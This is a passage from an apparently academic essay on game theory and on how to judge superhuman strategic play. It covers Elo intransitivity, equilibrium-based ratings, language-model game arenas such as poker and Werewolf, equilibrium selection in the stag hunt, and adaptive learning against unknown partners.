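Equal ratings mean an even match, and a lead of 400 points means about 10 wins in 11 games. Because each player has a single number, the odds must multiply. If A wins three games for every loss to B, and B does the same against C, then A wins nine for every loss to C.

This fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one entrant always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors, each wins one match and loses one. They therefore get equal ratings, and the formula predicts even matches, although the winner of every match is certain.

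Now enter a second copy of one program, count a draw as half a win, and let everyone play everyone equally often.

| Entrant | Average score, one of each | With a second scissors | With a second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Paper (each copy) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Scissors (each copy) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

With two copies of scissors among the players, rock has the best record. Fitting Elo ratings to these results puts rock about 183 points above paper, which implies that rock beats paper 74% of the time, when in fact it always loses to paper.

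Whether this is a distortion depends on whether the entrants represent the players one will actually meet. If half of those players throw scissors, rock is the best choice, and the average score correctly identifies it. But the entrants on a leaderboard are seldom a sample of any population, and a company can change everybody's score by submitting five versions of one program. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare language models' answers to prompts they write themselves. Popular kinds of prompt largely determine the ratings, and anyone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that suit it.

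### Ratings built on equilibria

An alternative is to treat the choice of program as a game in which each player picks one program from the list and the payoffs are the programs' average results against each other. One can then compute an equilibrium of this larger game and rate each program by how it does against opponents who choose according to that equilibrium. With rock, paper and two copies of scissors, the equilibrium puts a third of the probability on rock, a third on paper, and a third on the two scissors together. Every program then averages 0, and extra copies don't change the ratings.

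Rating policies against an equilibrium works well in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria have the same value. In other games the rating may depend on which equilibrium the designer uses, so the problem of equilibrium selection returns. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with coarse correlated equilibria. In this kind of equilibrium, an imaginary mediator draws a combination of policies from a publicly known distribution, and no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy instead of following the mediator. A policy's rating is the average payoff it earns when the mediator assigns it.

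There may be many such distributions. The 2022 paper recommends staying close to the strictest kind, where players lose the most by deviating, and then spreading the probability as evenly as possible. In the opera-and-football game, the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose an event and sends both people to it. The row player's rating is therefore 2 for the opera and 1 for the football.

Those are the payoffs of two people who have already coordinated. A newcomer with no mediator might earn nothing. Each player's favourite also gets the higher rating, so if both adopt their top-rated policy, one goes to the opera, the other to the football, and both earn 0. A player can use such a rating to see which policy is valuable inside a shared arrangement, but not to choose a policy for a first meeting.

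The choice of scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of two strategies. In a version of chicken where a crash is much worse than yielding, Marris and colleagues find that daring gets the higher equilibrium rating, because the mediator always pairs a player who dares with one who yields. But yielding has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to dare or yield.

When probability is spread evenly in a general-sum game, adding a copy of a program can change the distribution and therefore the ratings. To avoid this, Marris and colleagues (2025) rate a policy by how much a player would gain by switching to it from the mediator's plan, which in an equilibrium is never more than zero. Their method picks the distribution that makes the largest of these gains as low as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats the step for the remaining policies. The resulting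 ratings are unique, and copies do not affect them.

In the opera-and-football game, the answer is again the coin toss, under which the row player averages 1.5. Always going to the opera would average 1, for a rating of −0.5, and always going to the football would average 0.5, for a rating of −1. Each player's favourite event therefore still gets the higher rating, and players who follow the ratings still go to different events.

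Marris and colleagues argue for choosing the strictest equilibrium on the grounds that it is the most stable and that strict equilibria tend to have higher payoffs. A designer could sensibly adopt this criterion, but the rules of the game do not require the players to follow it.

Equilibrium ratings also tend to produce ties. In their head-to-head matches in the 2018/19 season of English football's Premier League, Chelsea came out ahead of Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace ahead of Leicester, and Leicester ahead of Chelsea, while Manchester City was only even with each of them. The 2022 method gives all four clubs the same rating, although Leicester and Crystal Palace finished in the middle of the table. The ordinary average is a better guide to which club would win most matches against the actual league. Both measures are relative to a population of opponents, but the equilibrium rating replaces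 the actual field with a hypothetical one in which everyone has chosen their entrant well.

### How arenas score language models

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models play each other at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, and scored each game differently. They used Elo ratings for chess and average winnings per 100 hands for poker, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets). In Werewolf, two of eight players are secretly werewolves who eliminate the others one by one, while the village debates and votes on whom to expel. Because some roles win more often than others, the researchers first computed each model's win rate in each role. They then built a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses the role that best separates them, and rated the models on an equilibrium of that game.

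| Model | Chess (of 11) | Poker (of 10) | Werewolf (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1st | 8th | 1st |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2nd | 6th | 2nd |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Grok 4 | 5th | 3rd | 7th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8th | 4th | 4th |

Among these models, which were current in February 2026, skill at one strategic game thus did not guarantee skill at another. The model that won at chess and Werewolf lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands at poker, where it folded too readily.

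The poker results also show how much a player's score can depend on its opponents. Grok 4 came third, with winnings of 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its winnings came from a few lopsided pairings, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player. If players were ranked by the number of opponents they beat, Grok 4 would place below the average entrant, and its winnings would probably shrink without the weakest players. GPT-5.2 beat all nine opponents, so it would still have a winning record against everyone else if any one of them were removed.

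The ranking was more stable in Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the eight models by the equilibrium rating, Elo and two methods from voting theory, and got the same order each time. The head-to-head results over all 31,472 games contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, so some cycles on smaller leaderboards may be noise. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview also improved the team in every role.

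This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the scoring rule, but weaker evidence that it would hold with different players, because all four methods used the same games among the same eight models. Even the equilibrium calculation starts from win rates averaged over whichever models filled the other seven seats, so different players would change its inputs. Werewolf is also less of a mixed-motive game than Diplomacy, because the roles fix the two teams at the start and each team wins or loses together.

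*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a larger competition, with 944 agents from 76 teams. The games were Colonel Blotto (a two-player contest over how to divide troops among battlefields), a three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf. The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate, and updates both according to how surprising each result is. TrueSkill can handle teams and matches with more than two players.

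TrueSkill rates players by the order in which they finish, which in a mixed-motive game differs from how much they earn. In the five-program tournament of the previous section, the program that always defects outscored each of its four opponents and so ranks first by matches won, but tit-for-tat had a higher total score. *MINDGAMES* therefore reports total rewards alongside the ratings.

In Secret Mafia, the field also distorted the ranking because a small group of agents kept making invalid moves, and an agent could climb by outlasting them as well as by playing well. The problem was much smaller in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers have since released a fixed pool of highly ranked agents that made few errors, and a set schedule of matches, so that anyone can score a new agent against the same opponents. This puts the population-relative definition into practice,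 but the pool consists of small open-weight models, so a high score against it is not evidence of how well an agent would do with people.

### When the population responds

People react to how others play. If a program takes six coins out of ten from modest negotiators, some of them will stop being modest, and others will start using the program. The program then faces a different population from the one it was measured against.

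The firm policy did best in the earlier pool of 90% modest and 10% fair people. Suppose copies of it now fill 30% of all seats and the remaining people play as before. Two firm players get nothing from each other, so the firm policy's average drops from 5.4 to 3.78. The fair policy drops to 3.5. The modest policy, which demands 4, still earns 4 from everyone and is now the best of the three, though it was the worst to begin with. It overtakes the firm policy once the copies fill about 26% of the seats.

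Ge and colleagues have a partial reply. In a large pool with random seating, each agent is a small part of anyone's experience, so a single agent is unlikely to make the average strategy change quickly. Their learning rules can keep up with slow changes, and they prove that no rule can keep up with fast ones. The reply is convincing for a single player among thousands of strangers, but much less so for a successful product, whose copies may soon make up a large part of the pool, or for a negotiator who meets the same few firms every year.

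A defender of this view can also include the other players' responses in the description of the population. Someone who adjusts their play by a fixed rule is following a single policy for the longer game, so a pool of such learners is still a fixed D, and some policy is a best response to it. In chicken, for example, daring every time is a best response to such a pool.

This rescues the definition but makes it harder to apply. The tester must know how people learn as well as how they play, and must run the test long enough to see them learn. A short trial with strangers would overrate the firm negotiator if the people it beat later shared their experiences with each other. The objection therefore mainly limits how long a measured result stays true, and does less to undermine the idea of a best strategy. Human records have the same limitation, since a style of bargaining or poker that made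 money against one generation may lose money against the next.

### What a claim of superhuman play must state

A claim that a program is superhuman in a mixed-motive game needs at least four details before anyone can check it.

The first thing to specify is the population, meaning who the other players are, which people serve as the human standard, and when the test took place. The claim "beats people at dividing coins" could be true in January and false in June if a tenth of the population changed its demands in between.

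The number of seats also matters, as does the number filled by the program's own copies. A firm negotiator does very well among modest people but earns nothing against another firm negotiator. With three or more seats, anyone claiming that a strategy is best should also state whether the organisers assign seats at random, because opponents who choose whom they play with may play as a group.

The scoring rule has to be explicit, because total payoff, matches won and an equilibrium rating can each rank a different player first. In poker, Grok 4 ranked third by winnings but below average by number of opponents beaten.

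Finally, anyone who calls a strategy best should state whether the players meet once or repeatedly, and whether they know each other's record. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is the best policy for a single round but a poor one for ten rounds against tit-for-tat.

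## The view that reasoning alone can pick the equilibrium

If good reasoning led every player to the same equilibrium, a strategist would need to know nothing about the other players except that they reason well. Some game theorists have therefore looked for a principle that selects one equilibrium in each game and that rational players could work out separately. A "superhuman strategist" could then simply be a player who applies this principle more accurately than people do.

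### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library or a bar would have worked just as well if both had chosen it. But the station was a traditional meeting place, so each student could expect the stranger to think of it too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for each player to expect the others to choose it.

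Focal points can also help when the players want different things. Schelling gave 40 people a version of the coin-splitting game, with $100 for each pair to divide. Every exact division is an equilibrium, but 36 of the 40 claimed $50.

The effect is sometimes weak. When Schelling asked pairs to name the same side of a coin, 16 of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other said heads. Two players, one drawn at random from each group, would match only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

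The New York question shows that people can coordinate without talking, and that they don't do it by reasoning from the payoffs, which are the same for every meeting place in the city. Someone who had never heard of Grand Central could not deduce the answer, however intelligent they were. A principle that works for all rational players could use only what is in the game itself.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

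John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory of how reasoning alone can pick the equilibrium in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Two of its criteria conflict in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters separately choose their prey. Catching a stag takes both hunters, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
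| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives no player less and at least one player more. Here the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium, because it gives each player 4 instead of 3.

But stag is riskier. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag earns 4p on average, while hare always earns 3. Stag is better only if p is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

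Risk dominance makes this comparison precise. For each equilibrium, take what each player would lose if they switched and the other player didn't, and multiply the two losses. A player who leaves the stag equilibrium gets 3 instead of 4, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A player who leaves the hare equilibrium gets 0 instead of 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. The equilibrium with the larger product, here hare, is risk-dominant.

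Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory recommended stag. In 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and made risk dominance the relevant criterion.

### Risk dominance from uncertainty about payoffs

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme argued for risk dominance using global games, in which each player privately receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

Suppose a hare is worth x instead of exactly 3, and each hunter estimates x with a small random error. Whatever the partner does, hunting hare is better if x is above 4, and hunting stag is better if x is below 0.

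A hunter whose estimate is just under 4 should choose hare too. The partner's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is a nearly even chance that it is above 4 and the partner will hunt hare. Stag therefore earns little more than 2 on average, while hare earns almost 4. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down to 2, where the two choices are equally good. It also works upwards from 0, so hunters with estimates below 2 should choose stag.

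The only policy that survives is to hunt hare if the estimate is above 2 and stag if it is below. If the true value is 3 and the errors are small, both players hunt hare. *Playing it Safe* (2023) gives the general result that in two-player games with two choices each and two strict equilibria, where a player who deviates alone always gets a lower payoff, players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero.

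The argument needs several assumptions:

- The players' estimates are private, and everyone knows how the errors arise.
- The players consider it possible that the payoffs are extreme enough to make either choice the best one regardless of the partner.
- Each player trusts the other to follow the whole chain of eliminations, which gets longer as the errors get smaller.

The theory of global games relies on private information to remove all but one equilibrium. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) shows that even in a simple global game, the usual threshold equilibrium no longer exists once players share information. It also quotes an experimental study that found only small differences in behaviour between people with private information and people with common information, so they may have been choosing for other reasons.

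### Risk dominance from rare mistakes

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed how the risk-dominant equilibrium could be selected without assuming that players reason so carefully. In their models, members of a population play the game repeatedly. They usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing, but occasionally make a mistake.

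Suppose 20 hunters meet at random, and in each round every hunter chooses the best reply to the previous round but has a 1% chance of doing the opposite. If everyone hunts stag, 5 simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch the group to hare, because each remaining stag hunter then sees only 14 stag hunters among the other 19, which is less than the three quarters needed to make stag the best reply. If everyone hunts hare, switching the group to stag takes 16 simultaneous mistakes. The switch from stag to hare happens about once in 700,000 rounds, and the switch from hare to stag about once in 2 × 10^28 rounds.

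Both changes become rarer as mistakes become rarer, but the change to stag becomes rare much faster, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run share of the time does not shrink to zero as the mistake rate approaches zero. Hunting hare is the only such outcome in this example.

This result assumes that players respond only to recent play, without planning ahead, and that mistakes are independent and equally likely regardless of what players earn. It also describes the very long run. A group that starts by hunting stag could continue for hundreds of thousands of rounds before the first change. If players instead imitate successful players, the population can end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

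Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, change how players experiment and get the opposite answer in the same stag hunt. Each player holds a belief about the other's policy, plays a nearly best reply to it, and regularly tests it against what the other has done. Players usually drop a belief that fails the test, but they also have a probability ξ^u of dropping one that passes, where u is the player's expected payoff and ξ is a small number. With ξ = 0.01, the chance of dropping a belief that passes is one in a million for a player earning 3 from hare and one in 100 million for a player earning 4 from stag. Stag lasts longer because players experiment less when they expect to earn more.

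Yang and Wu prove that their process selects the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player the most. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag, so stochastic stability can support either equilibrium depending on why players deviate.

Which equilibrium players reach can also depend on their attitudes to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies large populations in games where the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the one that better protects against the worst case. Sufficiently risk-seeking players end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-averse players at the safer one. In principle, a game's payoffs should already reflect these attitudes, but designers who train agents on points or money have to decide how the agents treat risk.

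### Learning algorithms with selection built in

Recent training methods build in a preference for some equilibria instead of leaving the result to the starting point. One approach is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for randomising. The agent then chooses better actions more often, but never with certainty. In the stag hunt, if both players hunt stag with probability p, the condition for a regularised equilibrium is

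p = 1 / (1 + e^((3 − 4p)/α)),

where α, the temperature, is the size of the bonus. At α = 1 the only solution is p ≈ 0.06. At α = 0.25 there are three, at almost 0, 0.87 and 0.97. A large enough bonus therefore leaves one equilibrium, but the players in it are partly choosing at random. If the designer starts at α = 1 and slowly lowers the temperature, the first solution leads to hare.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, apply this idea to groups of language models that work together on a task. They prove that the equilibrium is unique if the temperature is higher than a measure of how strongly the agents' choices affect each other. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, their method improved average accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when it only adjusted the models' settings and by 8.5 points when it also trained the models, compared with similar methods in each case. But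 they prove only that any limit as the bonus disappears is an equilibrium of the original game, not which equilibrium it is. Garrido-Merchán points out that removing the bonus completely brings back all the original difficulties.

In ordinary policy-gradient learning, each agent moves its policy a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff, treating the others' policies as fixed. In the stag hunt, two agents drift towards stag if both start out likely to hunt it, and towards hare otherwise. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) add a correction for how an agent's current policy will affect what the others learn next. Hunting stag more often makes stag more attractive to a partner who is learning, so it can raise the agent's later payoff even if it lowers its payoff now.

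In the stag hunt, the share of 441 combinations of starting policies that ended in cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the success rate over 100 runs rose from 8% to 37%. A version that corrected only for the agent's own future learning did no better than the ordinary method in either game, so the gain came from taking the partner's learning into account.

The method still ended in hare from most starting points, and results with neural networks were much weaker. In Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together, the version that corrected only for the partner's learning had the highest average score, largely because of a single run. The median score was zero for every method. Shcherbinin and colleagues also take the desired equilibrium as given, and say that choosing among efficiency, fairness and robustness is a normative question.

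*Phi-Actor-Critic* aims for an efficient correlated equilibrium. This is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium because players must have no reason to depart from the mediator's recommendation even after seeing it. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) train agents to maximise their total payoff, with a penalty when any agent's estimated gain from switching actions exceeds a limit. Their agents reached stag in the stag hunt, where the comparison methods tended to settle on hare. In Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly if players pick too many, they collected 134 points in total, against 117 and 94 for two standard methods. But the method that scored 117 divided its points more equally, so a designer who cared more about equality might prefer it.

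In all three projects, one team chooses the method and trains the agents together. The projects provide evidence that a designer can influence which equilibrium a group reaches, but not that a stranger would choose the same one.

### Coordinating on a principle

The principles pick different equilibria in the stag hunt, and several do not pick a unique one in the evening-out game, where one player prefers the opera and the other the football.

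| Principle | Stag hunt | Evening out |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Stag | No answer |
| Risk dominance | Hare | Tie between the two events |
| Best replies with rare mistakes | Hare | Tie between the two events |
| Best result for the worst-off player (Yang and Wu) | Stag | Tie between the two events |
| Highest total payoff | Stag | Tie between the two events |

If both hunters follow payoff dominance, they get 4 each, and if both follow risk dominance, they get 3 each. If they follow different principles, the one who follows payoff dominance gets 0 and the other gets 3. The choice between the two principles is therefore another stag hunt with the same payoffs. Applying a principle to this new game doesn't help, because the players would first have to agree on which principle to apply.

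Comparing how well the principles perform does not settle the choice between them, because the result depends on the partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different levels of risk aversion on a stag hunt played over many steps. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 as a team, while the most risk-averse agents hunted hare and earned about 20. When the experimenters added random deviations to the partner's play, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply and the hare hunters' returns barely changed.

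The evening-out game is harder still, because the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. If the players swap roles and the two events swap names, the game stays the same. A principle based only on the payoffs therefore provides no reason to favour the opera player over the football player, so the advice to both must be the same, such as "go to your own favourite with probability q".

If both follow this advice independently, each gets an average payoff of 3q(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0.75, but a player who expects the other to use q = 1/2 would do better to always choose their own favourite. The only equilibrium of this form is the randomised one, at q = 2/3, where the average payoff is lower. A public coin toss would give a higher average payoff, but only if the players already agree which side of the coin means opera.

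A player may also have a reason to manipulate the principle. In Yang and Wu's process, the opera and football equilibria normally both survive. If the football player starts experimenting as though each payoff were 0.1 lower, the opera equilibrium becomes less stable and only the football equilibrium survives. But the opera player can make the same change, which restores the tie. The players then disagree about how to learn instead of where to go, and who wins such contests is the subject of a separate literature on bargaining and commitment.

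### Shared culture and shared design

Defenders can reply that players only need a principle they share, not one that every possible reasoner would accept. Schelling's students had no proof that Grand Central was the rational choice, but many of them would have met there. People bring many such expectations to a game, for example that others will divide things equally or choose a well-known landmark.

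Language models may have absorbed many of these expectations from human writing, but whether the same things stand out to them is an empirical question. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on games of coordination, cooperation and competition. It warns that if different options stand out to models than to people, the two may fail to coordinate when they can communicate only a little.

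Machines can also share a design, so a company that supplies every player can give them all the same rule, much as a government decides which side of the road people drive on. For agents from separate training runs, methods such as Other-Play and off-belief learning are designed to avoid arbitrary conventions that a partner could not anticipate. Developers still have to adopt compatible methods, and if their agents will bargain with each other, each developer may prefer a method that favours its own agents.

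The reply explains how coordination can succeed, but it implies that reasoning from the payoffs is not enough. A strategist from another culture or laboratory would have to find out what the other players treat as obvious. A machine could be better at this than people, but its advantage would come from knowing more about the other players.

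## The view that fast adaptation to others is the skill that counts

A strategist may not need a policy that suits everyone if it can work out who it is playing with and adapt to them. On this view, the better strategist does well with more kinds of partners and finds the right response in fewer rounds. People who can join a new team or negotiate with strangers seem to have this skill.

The coin-splitting game illustrates what adaptation can add. Suppose it lasts ten rounds with the same partner, and both players see the demands after each round. As before, modest people always demand 4 of the 10 coins and everyone else demands 5. A player can open with a demand of 5, which earns 5 from anybody, and then demand 6 from partners who turn out to be modest. If 80% of people are modest, this player averages 5.72 coins per round, compared with 5 for always demanding 5 and 4.8 for always demanding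 6. Adapting earns more than either fixed demand unless nobody is modest or more than 98% of people are. The adaptive player has to know which kinds of people exist, but hardly anything about how common each kind is.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork, the field of AI research closest to this view, studies agents that join unfamiliar teammates without a chance to agree on a plan first. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) pose this problem as a challenge for AI researchers and compare it to strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist. Nobody knows who has a phone or medical training, and they may not share a language. Someone trained in first aid should examine the cyclist unless one of the others is a doctor, in which case they should find another way to help.

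To compare two agents, the tester draws a task and, from a pool of possible teammates, a team that can do it reasonably well, then removes one member at random and tries each agent in the empty place. After many draws, the agent whose teams have the higher total score ranks as the better ad hoc teammate. The ranking still depends on the pool, but the pool can be very broad, and the agents know only its limits, not which teammates they will get.

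Stone and colleagues liken such an agent to a toolbox, with a tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising the class. Responding well can also mean changing what a teammate knows. In one example, two players take turns on slot machines and want to maximise their combined winnings. The learner cannot use the best machine and always picks whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far. If an unlucky result has put the learner off the better of these two, the other player, who knows what every machine pays, can play it as a demonstration, giving up some money now so that the learner chooses better later.

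*JaxAHT* (2026) compared methods from this field using the same amount of compute for each and found that none was consistently best. Modelling teammates helped mainly in tasks where players take on different roles.

### Recognising a partner in a few rounds

In the coin-splitting game, a single demand reveals the partner's type. Evidence is usually less clear, and a player can weigh it with Bayes' rule. In the evening-out game, for example, a shared evening is worth 2 to the row player at the opera and 1 at the football. Suppose the row player knows that 80% of partners are easy-going and choose the opera on 70% of evenings, while the rest are football fans and choose it on 10% of evenings. Partners choose independently each evening, regardless of what the row player has done.

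Let w be the probability that the partner is easy-going. The partner then goes to the opera with probability

q = 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w).

The row player expects 2q from the opera and 1 − q from the football, so the opera is better when q is above 1/3, which means w is above 0.39.

After each evening, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the partner is easy-going by the probability that an easy-going partner would make the observed choice, divided by the probability that a football fan would. An easy-going partner goes to the football with probability 0.3 and a football fan with probability 0.9, so each evening at the football multiplies the odds by 1/3. The odds start at 4 to 1, and if the partner keeps going to the football they fall to 4/3, then 4/9, then 4/27.

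| Round | Probability that the partner is easy-going | Expected from opera | Expected from football | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.42 | Opera |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.56 | Opera |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.72 | Football |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.82 | Football |

Switching pays from round 3. The player has lost two evenings, and with a real football fan will now average 0.9 instead of 0.2.

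The player will sometimes be wrong, because an easy-going partner goes to the football twice in a row with probability 9%. But if the partner then goes to the opera once, the odds that they are easy-going rise by a factor of 7. This would raise the probability from 0.31 to 0.76, and the player would go back to the opera. Mistakes do little harm here because the partner doesn't react to them.

### Powers and Shoham's three criteria

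Designers of learning programs also need a standard that doesn't assume a particular opponent. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose three requirements for repeated two-player games:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent from a class that the designer names, the learner's average payoff comes close to what the best response to that opponent would earn.
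- Safety: against any other opponent, the average payoff at least comes close to the security level.
- Compatibility: with a copy of itself, the learner earns close to what it would get in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium payoff-dominates.

"Close" means within any margin ε the designer chooses, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner must come this close in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs.

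Compatibility is a separate requirement for play between copies, because the designer chooses both sides and can ask for more than a mutual best response. In the stag hunt, two copies that both hunt hare are best responding to each other and earn 3 each, but compatibility requires about 4, which they can get only by both hunting stag. In the evening-out game, compatibility requires only about 1, the payoff of the player who joins the other at the other's favourite, because neither shared evening is better for both players.

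An older standard requires the learner to earn at least as much as the best single move would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection does better against any fixed list of moves, so a learner that meets this standard must almost always defect. Against tit-for-tat it earns about 1 per round, while steady cooperation would earn 3. The standard does not account for how the learner's moves affect the opponent's.

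The program that Powers and Shoham built to meet their criteria begins by bullying, which means committing to the policy that would earn the most from an opponent who adapts to it. If the opponent draws every move from one fixed distribution, the program switches to the best response. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that has produced good payoffs, and responds to the opponent's recent play if not. Whenever its average payoff drops below the security level, it falls back on its maximin policy. In a tournament over a large collection of games, it did better than its ten rivals against every opponent except a copy of itself. A program that only bullies did better against that copy, because the copy always gives in to bullying.

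In this version, the named class contains only opponents who never react. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) widens it to opponents whose moves depend on the last k rounds, which includes tit-for-tat. The new program had the best results in nearly every kind of game tested, though it was weaker in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where no deal can benefit both players. Adapting to this wider class is slow because there are more histories to learn about. When each player has two moves, there are 4^k possible histories of k rounds, which is 64 for a memory of three rounds and over a million for a memory of ten.

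### A first move that cannot be undone

For some pairs of opponents, no learner can be sure of doing well against whichever one it faces. Suppose the game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One opponent plays grim trigger, which defects forever once the learner has defected. The other, which might be called a contrarian, cooperates forever if the learner defects in the first round, and otherwise defects forever. Both cooperate in the first round, so the learner can't tell them apart when it chooses its first move.

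| Learner's first move | Best long-run average against grim trigger | Best long-run average against the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 |

Whatever the learner does first, one of the two opponents will hold its average payoff to at most 1 when 3 or 5 was available. The learner finds out which opponent it has in round 2, too late for that knowledge to help.

Randomising doesn't help much. If the learner defects first with probability x, its expected average falls short of the best by at least 2x against grim trigger and 4(1 − x) against the contrarian. Both bounds equal 4/3 at x = 2/3, and any other x makes one of them larger.

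The only thing that helps the learner is knowing in advance how likely each opponent is. If grim trigger has probability r, cooperating first is worth 1 + 2r and defecting first is worth 5 − 4r, so the learner should cooperate when r is above 2/3. The best first move depends on these proportions, which the adaptive player in the coin-splitting game could nearly ignore.

The problem also arises with less unusual opponents than the contrarian. Powers and Shoham give the example of grim trigger and an opponent who always cooperates. The best response to the unconditional cooperator is to defect every time, which earns 5 per round. But the learner has to defect at least once to tell the two apart, and that ends cooperation with grim trigger. A learner can do well against both grim trigger and an opponent who always defects, because telling them apart does no permanent damage. The learner cooperates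 once, sees the reply, and loses at most one point, which doesn't affect its long-run average.

### Opponents who anticipate the learning

An opponent can also exploit a learner's best responses. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma always defects after the learner defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after the learner cooperates. The learner can earn 1 per round by always defecting, 1.7 by alternating, or 1.8 by always cooperating, and no other pattern earns more. A perfect learner therefore always cooperates, earning 1.8 per round while its opponent earns 3.8.

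This is a simple form of extortion. A player who resisted it by always defecting would limit both players to a payoff of 1. Whether resisting would benefit that player is a question about commitment in bargaining.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced the effect with trained agents. They trained sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly drawn opponents. The agents learned to identify an opponent and settle on the best response within a single game, without any change to their internal settings. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one.

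When two extortionists trained against each other, however, each made the other more cooperative. Agents that trained against a mixture of fixed opponents and other learners also learned to cooperate. They learned to defect if the researchers told them whom they were facing or let them train only against another learner. So the same weakness that lets a stranger exploit an adaptive agent can lead two adaptive agents to cooperate, at least with small networks in one game. This does little to help an agent that meets an extortionist after it has finished training.

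### Beliefs that cannot cover everyone

The Bayesian player in the evening-out game started with a list of possible partners that included the real one. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed more generally that if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to the way the others really play, and each player chooses best responses to their beliefs, the players will learn to predict each other and their play will approach an equilibrium of the repeated game.

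The patterns a player considers may not include the one the other player is really following, because the other player is also learning and responding. In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player believes that the other follows some fixed pattern from a long list, and chooses the best reply to that belief. If both real patterns were on the lists, both players would eventually predict each other correctly. The row player would then always match the column player's coin and the column player would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one of them must be playing something that the other had ruled out.

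John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this happens in a large class of repeated games. Roughly, if players can learn to predict every policy in a sufficiently varied set, their own best responses fall outside that set. So in these games, players' beliefs can't both be broad and allow for opponents who play optimally given equally broad beliefs.

Under the theorem, a learner can still do very well against simpler opponents, but two equally sophisticated learners cannot both count on their methods to figure the other out. This is a reason to doubt that adaptation alone will determine how superhuman strategists play each other.

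### Forgiving partners from a narrow range

Defenders of the view can answer that grim trigger and the contrarian are inventions, and that real partners forgive. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that tries defecting once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, a loss of one point.

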